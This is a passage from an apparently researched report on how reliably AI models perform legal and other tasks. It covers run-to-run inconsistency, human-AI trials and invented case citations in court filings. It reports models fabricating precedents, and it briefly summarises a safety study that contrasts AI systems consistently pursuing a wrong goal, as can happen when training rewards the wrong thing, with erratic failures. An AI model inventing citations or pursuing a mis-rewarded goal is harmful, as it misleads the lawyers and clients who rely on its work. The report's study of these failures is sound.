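Precedent search was the only task on which the lawyer beat every model. A manual check showed that the models' cases were all either invented or irrelevant to the dispute. Claude 3 scored highest on drafting, with the lawyer close behind. Every model outscored the lawyer on advice, and Claude 3 wrote the highest-rated judgment.

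Hemrajani suggests that the models had seen little Indian case law in training. Most of them also had no way to search for it. Their complete failure at finding precedents is therefore a poor guide to how current agents with legal databases would perform. The ranking of the tasks is still informative, because the same models, given the same facts, wrote acceptable documents but could not supply one usable precedent.

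The study used only one dispute and one junior lawyer, and each model did each task once. The students also marked the lawyer down for brevity, as the graders in the Vals AI report may have done. Such graders might rate a detailed but unreliable judgment above a short, sound one, though an invented precedent is easier to expose.

Law students are not practising lawyers, and the same score on a five-point scale may mean something different for a complaint than for a list of cases. Still, this weakness at search matches the low scores for statutes in *PLawBench* and *ChJGBench*. Those scores come from comparing parts of the same answers, and the tests involve different countries, models and graders.

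### What a single run can't reveal

Drozdov and colleagues ran each model only once on every question, so their results don't show whether a model would fail the same question again. The clustering of missed criteria could mean that some questions are difficult on every run, but it could also come from a poor first search that spoiled several parts of an answer that would have been correct on another run.

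For its 2025 report, Vals AI submitted each question at least three times to reduce the effect of variation, but the published scores don't show how much each product's answers varied.

*ChJGBench* reports three runs, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. For most models and measures, the standard deviation between the three average scores was below 0.01. But an average over so many cases would be fairly steady even if individual scores changed a lot between runs. If each of the 1,650 civil judgments had an even chance of scoring 0 or 1, the average would typically move by only about 0.012 from run to run. The published averages therefore don't show whether the same judgments scored well each time.

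## Experiments that repeat the same task

Researchers have given models the same legal questions, AI agent tasks and simple puzzles more than once to find out whether they would fail the same ones again. They found inconsistency in every experiment, but their results differ on whether newer models are more consistent.

### A thousand runs of each legal task

National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) is a researcher's summary of an experiment on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Each model did each task 1,000 times, under settings that should make its output as consistent as possible. Two answers counted as consistent if they meant the same thing, as "No" and "Unenforceable" do when the question is whether a contract clause is enforceable.

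The full study is probably *Stochastic Justice: Legal Inconsistency by Human and AI* (2025) by Or Cohen-Sasson, who directs the Miami Law & AI Lab. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, recommends *Stochastic Justice* on this subject.

The knowledge tasks were multiple-choice questions like those on a bar exam. In the analysis tasks, the models applied legal principles to new facts, and in the research tasks they had to identify and cite authorities. The ranges below cover all four models.

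| Type of task | Consistency on complex tasks | Consistency on simpler tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research | Below 26% | 21–75% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on complex tasks overall, but its reasoning and conclusion were consistent only 57 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4 did best on simpler tasks but still reached a different conclusion about once in fifteen attempts.

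The simpler tasks had fewer and shorter parts. This may explain much of their advantage, because inconsistency can compound over the parts of a task, as errors do.

The form of the answer may also explain part of the gap between knowledge and research. A multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, but a research question may have many good ones. If six cases support a point and a memo needs to cite three, there are 20 possible sets, so two sound memos could easily cite different cases. Some of the inconsistency in research may therefore be harmless.

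The experiment measured agreement, not correctness, so a model that applied the overruled *Casey* test every time would get a perfect score. It included no drafting tasks, so the results don't show whether the law firm's assistant would write clauses that protect the client every time. The 12,000 tests in the article's title are only a dozen combinations of model and task, each run 1,000 times. That many runs give a precise figure for one task but reveal little about other tasks of the same type.

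### Cases on which judges disagreed

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 close federal appeals, in which a panel of three judges had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, and change the names so that other models wouldn't recognise the case. They then asked each of three models 20 times per case which party should win, at a temperature of zero.

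Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once in 20 runs on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. These counts include questions on which a model nearly always gave the same answer. If a model favors the other party on just 5 percent of runs, there is a 64 percent chance that 20 runs will include at least one such answer, compared with 23 percent for five runs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions on which nearly all 20 answers agreed.

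A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments. In a free speech case, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial activity went further than necessary, and each of the three models produced answers on both sides. A lawyer who asked once would get a well-argued answer with no sign that the next one might reach the opposite conclusion.

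Claude 3.5 was the most consistent of the three models but agreed with the courts only 53 percent of the time. Its answers changed on just 53 of the 500 questions, so it must have favored the losing party on all 20 runs for at least 185 of the others. Those answers aren't necessarily wrong, since one judge in each case also favored the losing party. But a lawyer who took 20 identical answers as a prediction of the court's decision would often have been mistaken.

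The models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected if their instability had been unrelated. The correlations between their stability scores were low, from 0.12 to 0.18. Hardy and colleagues found that models largely struggle with the same tasks, so poor performance may overlap across models more than instability does.

### When consistency suggests a correct answer

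On many tasks, consistent behaviour is still evidence of a correct answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by four models on 200 questions. When an agent used at most two different sequences of actions across its runs of a question, its accuracy was 82 to 87 percent, depending on the model. When it used four or more, accuracy was 41 to 65 percent.

Part of that gap comes from difficulty, because hard questions can make agents both less consistent and less accurate. Among the 132 easiest questions, consistent runs had a smaller advantage in accuracy, from 7 to 17 percentage points for three models and about zero for the fourth. Consistency was least useful as a sign of correctness on the 36 hardest questions, where a lawyer would most want one. On those questions, consistent runs were less accurate than inconsistent ones for three of the four models. One possible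 reason is that the obvious approach, which works on easy questions, leads to the same mistake every time on hard ones.

### Agents under ordinary and altered conditions

An agent's results can vary more than those of a model that answers in one step, because each action affects what the agent does next. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an airline's customer service agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

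Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each task, introduced faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20 percent, and changed details such as date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever possible.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so an agent that could do a task often failed when it tried again. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Their costs also varied, especially on GAIA. A firm could therefore receive five similar research memos and still struggle to predict the bill or audit the method.

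Technical faults and format changes did little harm to most models, but sensitivity to wording differed widely. One speculative explanation is that a failed database query usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, whereas an agent that misunderstands a customer who writes "end my plan" gets no error message. Rabanser and colleagues point out that they tested only some of the faults and format changes that agents meet in practice.

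Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Claude models did particularly well. But calibration alone doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and states 70 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its successes and failures look the same. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination:

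discrimination = share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher stated confidence

Discrimination generally improved in recent models on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

The study's main claim is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability (the average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability) rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

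Some of the slow progress comes from how the score is averaged. Resistance to faults and to format changes make up two ninths of the score, and most models were already near the maximum on both. Another two ninths measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. A firm that only wants correct research may not care about the steps. But the low outcome consistency is a problem however one combines the scores.

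Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Another possible explanation is that smaller models fail more tasks on every attempt, which also counts as consistent. Reasoning models such as o1 were generally more reliable than others.

The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers removed 24 of the original 50 for errors such as wrong answer keys. A single task therefore changes the success rate by almost 4 percentage points. Removing the faulty tasks also improved the calibration scores, since an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have given different results.

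### Simple questions that models sometimes fail

Failures on difficult tasks may come from a lack of ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how dependable 18 recent models are on work within their ability, using questions that most people can answer. For one question, the models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them.

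The test has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every prompt six times without tools.

The main score, family pass^4, estimates the probability that a model answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers:

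family pass^4 = the product, over the four prompts, of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct answers out of six, and the final score is the average over all families. The measure is very strict. Six runs can form 15 different groups of four, and if one run failed, only five of those groups exclude it. A family with 23 correct answers out of 24 therefore scores only 33 percent.

The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 18.6 percent. Yet every model had at least a 98 percent chance of getting some version of the task right at least once in 16 answers.

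On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts on which its results varied. The split differed between models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on at least one of four attempts at a prompt 97.9 percent of the time and on all four 97.5 percent of the time, so its few failures were almost all stable, like those of assistant B in the first section. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's figures were 83.6 and 52.6 percent, so many of its failures were erratic.

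Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass^4 of 93.8 percent on single prompts. Its family pass^4 was 80.5 percent, compared with the 77.4 percent (0.938^4) expected if failures on different prompts were unrelated. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had only one prompt with failures. A firm that tests one version of a question therefore learns less about similar questions than it might expect.

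However, different models often failed the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three prompts had 11 between them. The researchers had checked that the variant was clear and used the same logic as the others, so it evidently contained a difficulty they hadn't anticipated.

The results are a clear case of jaggedness, because categories that were hard for people were often easy for models, and vice versa. In the larger set of original prompts from which the researchers chose, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

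More reasoning improved consistency mainly on text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual tasks. Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of all wrong answers, so the overall scores are a poor guide to performance on legal work, which is mostly text. On families without images, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 percent.

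The results also overstate how often models fail on ordinary simple questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail during development. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, but they may share weaknesses with the older models.

Four people tried each original prompt once, and they were right 90.8 percent of the time on the prompts kept for the final test. The top models scored higher on a single try. Nobody measured whether a person would answer correctly on all 16 attempts, so the test doesn't show that people are more reliable than models.

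### Dividing errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is erratic. They split error into bias, which is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results differ between runs:

error = bias² + variance

Assistants B and C from the first section illustrate the split between bias and variance. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is 1. C succeeds on three runs out of five, so its average is 0.6 and its bias is 0.4. Its squared bias is 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. These add up to 0.40, the same as its failure rate, and variance makes up 60 percent of the total. B also fails 40 percent of the time, but it always fails the same tasks, so its variance is zero and its error is entirely bias.

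For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version for probabilities:

error = D(y, f̄) + average of D(f̄, f)

Here y gives the right answer a probability of 1, f contains the model's probabilities on one run, and f̄ combines the probabilities from all the model's runs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Other ways of splitting the error gave similar patterns.

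The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and software repairs. On all of these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Hard questions tend to require more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance made up a larger share of their error. So difficulty can't be the whole explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the variation. A model may reason for longer because it has already made a mistake.

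A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So telling an assistant to think less wouldn't necessarily give a firm steadier answers.

The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on a test of general knowledge. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the errors on easy questions, but its share stayed the same or rose on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy.

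Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the variance itself is smaller. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, while a larger model has 0.10 and 0.15. Variance's share of the error rises from 40 to 60 percent, but the larger model varies less and is more accurate. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the Qwen3 models grew, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

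Hägele and colleagues also averaged the probabilities from several runs of o4-mini. As theory predicts, the bias didn't change and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, so averaging ten runs would cut the variance to a tenth. But averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as one that sends emails.

Their main concern is AI safety. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal would show bias, while one that fails unpredictably would show variance. They conclude that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the training goals for their tasks were sound, and they warn that bias could dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing.

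### Whether newer models are steadier

*Humanity's First Exam* provides the best evidence that newer models are steadier. The table compares four models with later versions that share their names, each at its highest tested reasoning effort. The figures are for single prompts, not families of prompts.

| Older and newer version | At least one of four attempts succeeds | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|
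| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.0%, 97.9% | 94.9%, 97.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.8%, 98.4% | 93.7%, 95.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.9%, 95.3% | 80.7%, 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9%, 91.9% | 75.8%, 81.7% |

The gap between the two measures shrank in every pair. Astra is the clearest case, because the newer version could solve no more of the prompts than the older one but solved them more consistently. This advantage depended on reasoning effort. At low effort, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra used much less reasoning than GPT-6 Astra, and its family pass^4 was 74.3 percent against 80.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

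Rabanser and colleagues found much less progress, but they used different measures. Suppose an older and a newer model each do the same 100 tasks many times.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that always succeed | 30 | 60 |
| Tasks that succeed half the time | 10 | 20 |
| Tasks that always fail | 60 | 20 |
| Average success rate | 35% | 70% |
| pass^4 | 31% | 61% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.90 | 0.80 |
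| Variance as a share of error | 4% | 17% |

The newer model is twice as likely to succeed four times in a row, yet its outcome consistency is lower and variance makes up a larger share of its error. Of the tasks that the older model consistently failed, the newer one succeeds on many and gives erratic results on some. By Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's measure, it would be unstable on twice as many tasks. A user who needs correct answers would prefer the newer model on every task where it has improved. But it may be harder to supervise, because more of its failures are on tasks that it sometimes gets right.

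These invented numbers don't prove that the choice of measure caused the disagreement, but it probably explains some of it. On very easy tasks, better accuracy also brings better consistency, but on harder tasks such as those in GAIA, a model can become more accurate but less consistent.

The models' release dates may matter too. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested date from mid-2026, while most of those in *Humanity's First Exam* are more recent. Someone would have to run the newer models on the same agent tasks to tell whether they have become steadier at them.

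Hägele and colleagues compared sizes within one model family rather than older and newer models, which may also differ in their training and in how much they reason. Their results on reasoning are easier to reconcile with the other studies, because a larger reasoning budget can make a model steadier overall even if its unusually long runs are more erratic. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable, and Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning effort usually raised consistency. In the legal test, o1 was unstable on 28 percent of a sample of 50 questions, compared with 43 percent of the full set for GPT-4o, even though o1 ran at a temperature of 1.

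The two legal experiments show that the type of task can matter more than the choice of model. On complex tasks, all four models in the National Law Review article were at least 97 percent consistent on knowledge questions and below 26 percent on research, a gap much larger than any difference between the models. The experiments can't show a trend, because they used different tasks and measures, and the models they tested were all available by 2025.

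None of these experiments repeated a drafting task or checked whether repeated searches for precedent gave correct results. Someone could fill that gap by running older and newer models several times on the same drafting, search and explanation tasks, and grading every answer.

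## What happens when people use these systems at work

In most of the tests so far, models worked alone. In an office, a person decides which tasks to give an assistant, then reads and corrects its output. That person can catch a bad answer, but a convincing one can mislead someone who would have done better without the assistant. The evidence comes from randomized trials, in which only some people are given an AI tool, and from records of real use.

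### Consultants with GPT-4

In the 2023 trial that gave the "jagged frontier" its name, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompt writing (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*).

Some of the consultants developed a new product and planned its launch, a job with 18 parts. *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the work, finished 25.1 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality.

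The others analysed a business case that the researchers had designed for the model to get wrong. To solve it, a consultant had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants reached the right answer. In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0 and 70.6 percent did.

On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, from 84.5 percent. At least 22 percent of the consultants who would have been right on their own must therefore have been wrong when they used the model (19 divided by 84.5). Those who did worse with AI tended to adopt its output without questioning it.

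The case was a single task chosen because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the 19 points don't measure how often AI makes consultants worse at their jobs. A current model might well solve the task. The more durable finding is that people accepted a wrong answer to a task they could do themselves.

GPT-4 also narrowed the performance gap between consultants. On the product tasks, the weaker half improved by 43 percent and the stronger half by 17 percent. Their ideas also became more alike, which may be a drawback in creative work.

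### Law students with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a similar trial with law students in the summer of 2023. After about two hours of video training, 59 students each did four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without. They drafted a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a house painter's contract, a page of an employee handbook, and a memo advising a client about a product warning. The researchers graded the work without knowing which pieces had been done with AI.

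| Task | Average grade without and with GPT-4 (out of 4.0) | Change in grade (95% interval) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3.00, 3.24 | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | −32% |
| Complaint | 3.14, 3.31 | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | −24% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20, 3.26 | +0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | −21% |
| Client memo | 2.92, 2.85 | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.18) | −12% |

GPT-4 saved time on every task, but the gain in quality was statistically significant only for the contract. Quality hardly improved on the handbook page, the only task that required students to find the law themselves.

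This fits the familiar pattern in which models help more with drafting than with research or analysis, but a difference between the two groups of students could also explain it. One group used GPT-4 for the contract and complaint, and the other used it for the handbook and memo. Suppose GPT-4 raised every grade by 0.1, and the first group would have scored 0.1 higher than the second without it. The measured gain would then be 0.2 on the contract and complaint and zero on the other two tasks, which is close to the actual averages. The groups had roughly similar law school grades when the trial began, but a difference that small could easily remain.

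The trial also measured how much the quality of work depended on who did it. For two students whose grades on another task differed by one point, the expected gap on the complaint was 0.66 points without GPT-4 and 0.16 with it. On the contract, the gap fell from 0.56 to 0.19. GPT-4 had no such effect on the handbook or the memo, where it helped students little.

### A reasoning model and a retrieval tool

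The next trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources and supplies ready-made prompts. In October 2024, 127 law students each did two assignments with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI. The researchers randomized the combinations, which avoids the problem with the two fixed groups in the earlier trial.

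Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the assignments on which each tool improved overall quality.

| Assignment | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal memo | Improved | Improved |
| Analysis of a complaint | Improved | Improved |
| Motion to consolidate cases | Improved | Improved |
| Persuasive letter | Improved | No clear gain |
| Client email | No clear gain | Improved |
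| Nondisclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |

Where the tools helped, o1-preview raised quality by about 10 to 28 percent and Vincent by 8 to 15 percent, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Both tools also saved time on five of the six assignments, o1-preview by 12 to 28 percent and Vincent by 14 to 37 percent.

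In the 2023 trial, AI improved the contract most and the memo not at all. In the 2024 trial, both tools improved the memo but not the contract. The newer tools may have been better at analysis, but the contracts also differed, since one was for a house painter and the other was a nondisclosure agreement. With only one contract in each, neither trial shows whether AI helps with contracts in general.

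The students' work became clearer, better organised and more professional, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. Accuracy improved much less, except when students used o1-preview for the complaint analysis, where everything they needed was in one document. Vincent lowered accuracy on one assignment. J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, says in Needham (2025), *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, that lawyers are by and large no worse off with AI. That fairly summarises overall quality, but a supervisor who relies on polish as a sign of careful work could easily miss a mistake.

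The graders found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, 3 in the work done with Vincent and 4 in the work done without AI. Retrieval probably helped, since Vincent could draw on real sources, but the numbers are small. If hallucinations were equally likely with o1-preview and without AI, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12 percent of the time. Dividing these totals among six assignments would tell us almost nothing about which kinds of work lead to more invented material.

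### The 2026 trial

A third trial tested whether AI weakens lawyers' own reasoning. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four stages, which about 100 students completed in order:

1. Students had 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a memo stating a rule. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro.
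2. Everyone took a short multiple-choice test without AI, the sources or their memos.
3. Everyone applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, but with their own memo from the first stage.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

Students who used Gemini in the first stage finished faster and did 50 to 70 percent better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. This is a much larger gain than in the earlier trials. The task may have suited the model unusually well because the students could use only the five sources they were given.

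The same students also did better in the third stage, when nobody had AI. Minnesota Law's account suggests that early use of AI had strengthened their independent reasoning. But they had better memos to work from, since they had written them with Gemini. The multiple-choice test is a cleaner measure of what they had learned, because students took it without the memos. The researchers had predicted that AI would reduce comprehension, but the test showed no such loss, though it can't rule out harm from years of use.

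In the last stage, weak drafts often improved, while some strong ones got worse. Careless use of AI is one possible reason, but chance would produce part of this pattern. An unusually high grade often reflects some luck in the writing or the grading, so the draft's next grade will tend to be lower. Both groups revised with Gemini, so nobody knows how the strong drafts would have fared without it.

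Developers have since replaced every model in these trials, so the measured gains are out of date, and the list of tasks that benefit may be too. How people treat a plausible answer may change more slowly. All three legal trials used students, whose skills and habits differ from those of experienced lawyers, and none gave them the kind of research agent that now scores highest on tests of precedent search.

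### Whether people can tell where a model will fail

Uneven quality is much less of a problem if users know when not to use the assistant. They usually have to infer this from a few of its answers, as they would with a new colleague.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge the chances of success on one question after seeing whether an answer to another was right. They call the rule people use to do this the human generalization function. They collected about 19,000 examples of these judgments across 79 kinds of task and found them regular enough for a program to learn to predict.

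The researchers then compared the predictions with how real models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

A more capable assistant can do more harm than a weaker one if people trust it with too many tasks. In an invented example, an old assistant can do 60 out of 100 tasks and a new one can do 80. The old assistant makes obvious mistakes, so a lawyer trusts it with only 20 easy tasks, and it gets 19 right. The new one makes a better impression, so the lawyer gives it 90 tasks, and it gets 75 right and 15 wrong. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the new assistant is more useful, with a net benefit of 60 against 18. If a mistake does ten times as much harm, the old assistant has a net benefit of 9, while the new one does net harm of 75.

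GPT-4 is now old, but models' weak spots still differ from people's. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the kinds of question people found hard were often easy for recent models, and vice versa. The test measured performance but did not ask people to predict it.

The law students in the 2023 trial seem to have judged accurately where GPT-4 helped them most. After finishing, but before learning their grades, they ranked it most helpful on the contract, followed by the complaint, the handbook and the memo. The measured gains in quality followed exactly the same order, which a random ranking of four tasks has a 1 in 24 chance of matching. But the time saved also followed this order, so the students may have been ranking the tasks by how much faster they finished, which they could notice without knowing whether their work was better.

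In the later trial, o1-preview improved the quality of students' work more than Vincent did, and Vincent saved them at least as much time. Yet the students thought that o1-preview helped more with speed and Vincent more with quality.

Both groups of students were also judging tasks they had just done. A lawyer deciding whether to use an AI assistant has to predict failure on a new task, which is harder. The consultants' results are discouraging here, because many of them didn't recognise a wrong answer even after seeing it.

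### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

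The number of cases appears to be falling. The database contains 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools.

Some of the fall is probably due to a delay in finding cases. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, recorded a total of 2,184 cases from the database's October 10 update. The total then rose by 150 in about six weeks, although only 117 cases in the whole database were from October or later. At least 33 of the added cases must have been from before October, so the third-quarter count may still rise. Courts also take time to rule on a filing, so a November decision may concern a model from the spring or earlier.

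Even a complete count would not give a failure rate. A case enters the database only after a chain of events:

cases recorded = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation that the filer misses × share that a court notices and Charlotin finds

The number of cases fell 19 percent, from 462 to 376, but nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted. Assuming courts were equally vigilant throughout, the rate of cases per AI-assisted filing fell by 59 percent if the number of such filings doubled over the same period, and rose by 63 percent if it halved.

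Lawyers' use of AI has probably grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Summer associates write few court filings, but if other lawyers' use has also grown, the true improvement may be larger than the counts suggest. But lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully, in which case less of the improvement comes from the models.

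Because the number of AI-assisted filings is unknown, people also disagree about how serious the problem is. A thousand cases would be 0.1 percent of a million AI-assisted filings, but 2 percent of 50,000. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a separate British list, had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and still considers it significant. His list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries in October.

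Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill counted, and lawyers account for 587. In Lee's collection, 64 percent of entries involve people representing themselves. People without a lawyer may check less carefully or have worse tools, but they may also use AI more often. Lee warns against reading his figures as error rates.

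Comparisons between tools are even weaker. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the database's 587 American cases involving lawyers. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead only because it is more popular. The cases involving legal products show that lawyers who pay for a specialist tool still need to check its output.

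The database also provides little evidence about the other two jobs in the law firm, drafting and explanation. An opposing lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but a badly drafted indemnity clause may cause no trouble until someone sues years later, and most poor explanations will never reach a court. Even in research, a citation to a real but overruled case is harder to spot than an invented one. If models now invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, the database's count could fall much faster than the number of bad filings.

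*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million academic papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors. This audit didn't depend on someone noticing an error and complaining, so it could find the ones that everybody had missed. A similar check of a random sample of court filings would show what share contain invented citations. To calculate the rate for AI-assisted filings, researchers would also have to find out which filers had used AI.

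### Success rates in everyday use

AI companies can see attempts as well as failures. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026 used Claude to judge from conversation records whether Claude had completed the user's task. Claude judged that it had succeeded at 70 percent of consumer-app tasks that required less than a high school education and 66 percent of those that required a college degree. Among tasks that businesses sent through their own software, the success rate fell from about 60 percent for work that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent for work that would take five hours or more.

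The 4-point gap in the app is surprisingly small, but users chose the tasks. Suppose a lawyer has 100 difficult research questions, and the assistant could answer 30 of them. If she gives it only the 20 that look most promising and it answers 14, the records will show a success rate of 70 percent. A model's weak spots become less visible in usage data as people get better at avoiding them. If people save AI for problems they can't solve themselves, the records will make it look worse than it is.

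Users also affect the result after choosing a task. In a conversation, they can correct a misunderstanding or break a long job into steps, so a success may be partly due to the user.

The success figures are also better evidence that a task appeared to go well than that the work was sound, because success is judged from the conversation. A transcript can show that the user thanked the assistant for a contract clause, but not that the clause failed in a dispute two years later. An answer with an invented citation would count as a success if neither the user nor the model judging the conversation noticed the error.

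### Common effects and rare failures

Trials avoid the selection problem because the researchers assign the tasks and know how many people attempted each one. They are therefore the better evidence on whether AI improves a memo or saves time, but they are poorly suited to measuring rare failures. In the trial of o1-preview and Vincent, students produced at most 254 pieces of work under each condition. If one piece in a thousand contained a disastrous error, a sample of 254 would have a 78 percent chance of including no such error.

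Court records can reveal such errors because they cover a vast amount of work, done with current tools and under real deadlines by people who had strong reasons to check it. *Mata v. Avianca* showed that lawyers could file invented cases and then defend them, which no experiment had tested. But people who caught the mistake never appear in a court's decision, whereas an experiment can count them.

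## What the spread implies for audits

The tests, trials and court records described so far concern other people's assistants, tasks and users. A law firm that wants to know how its own assistant performs has to audit it by checking a sample of its outputs and inferring how the rest will turn out. The spread of the results, as well as their average, affects what the auditor can infer.

### What each pattern supports

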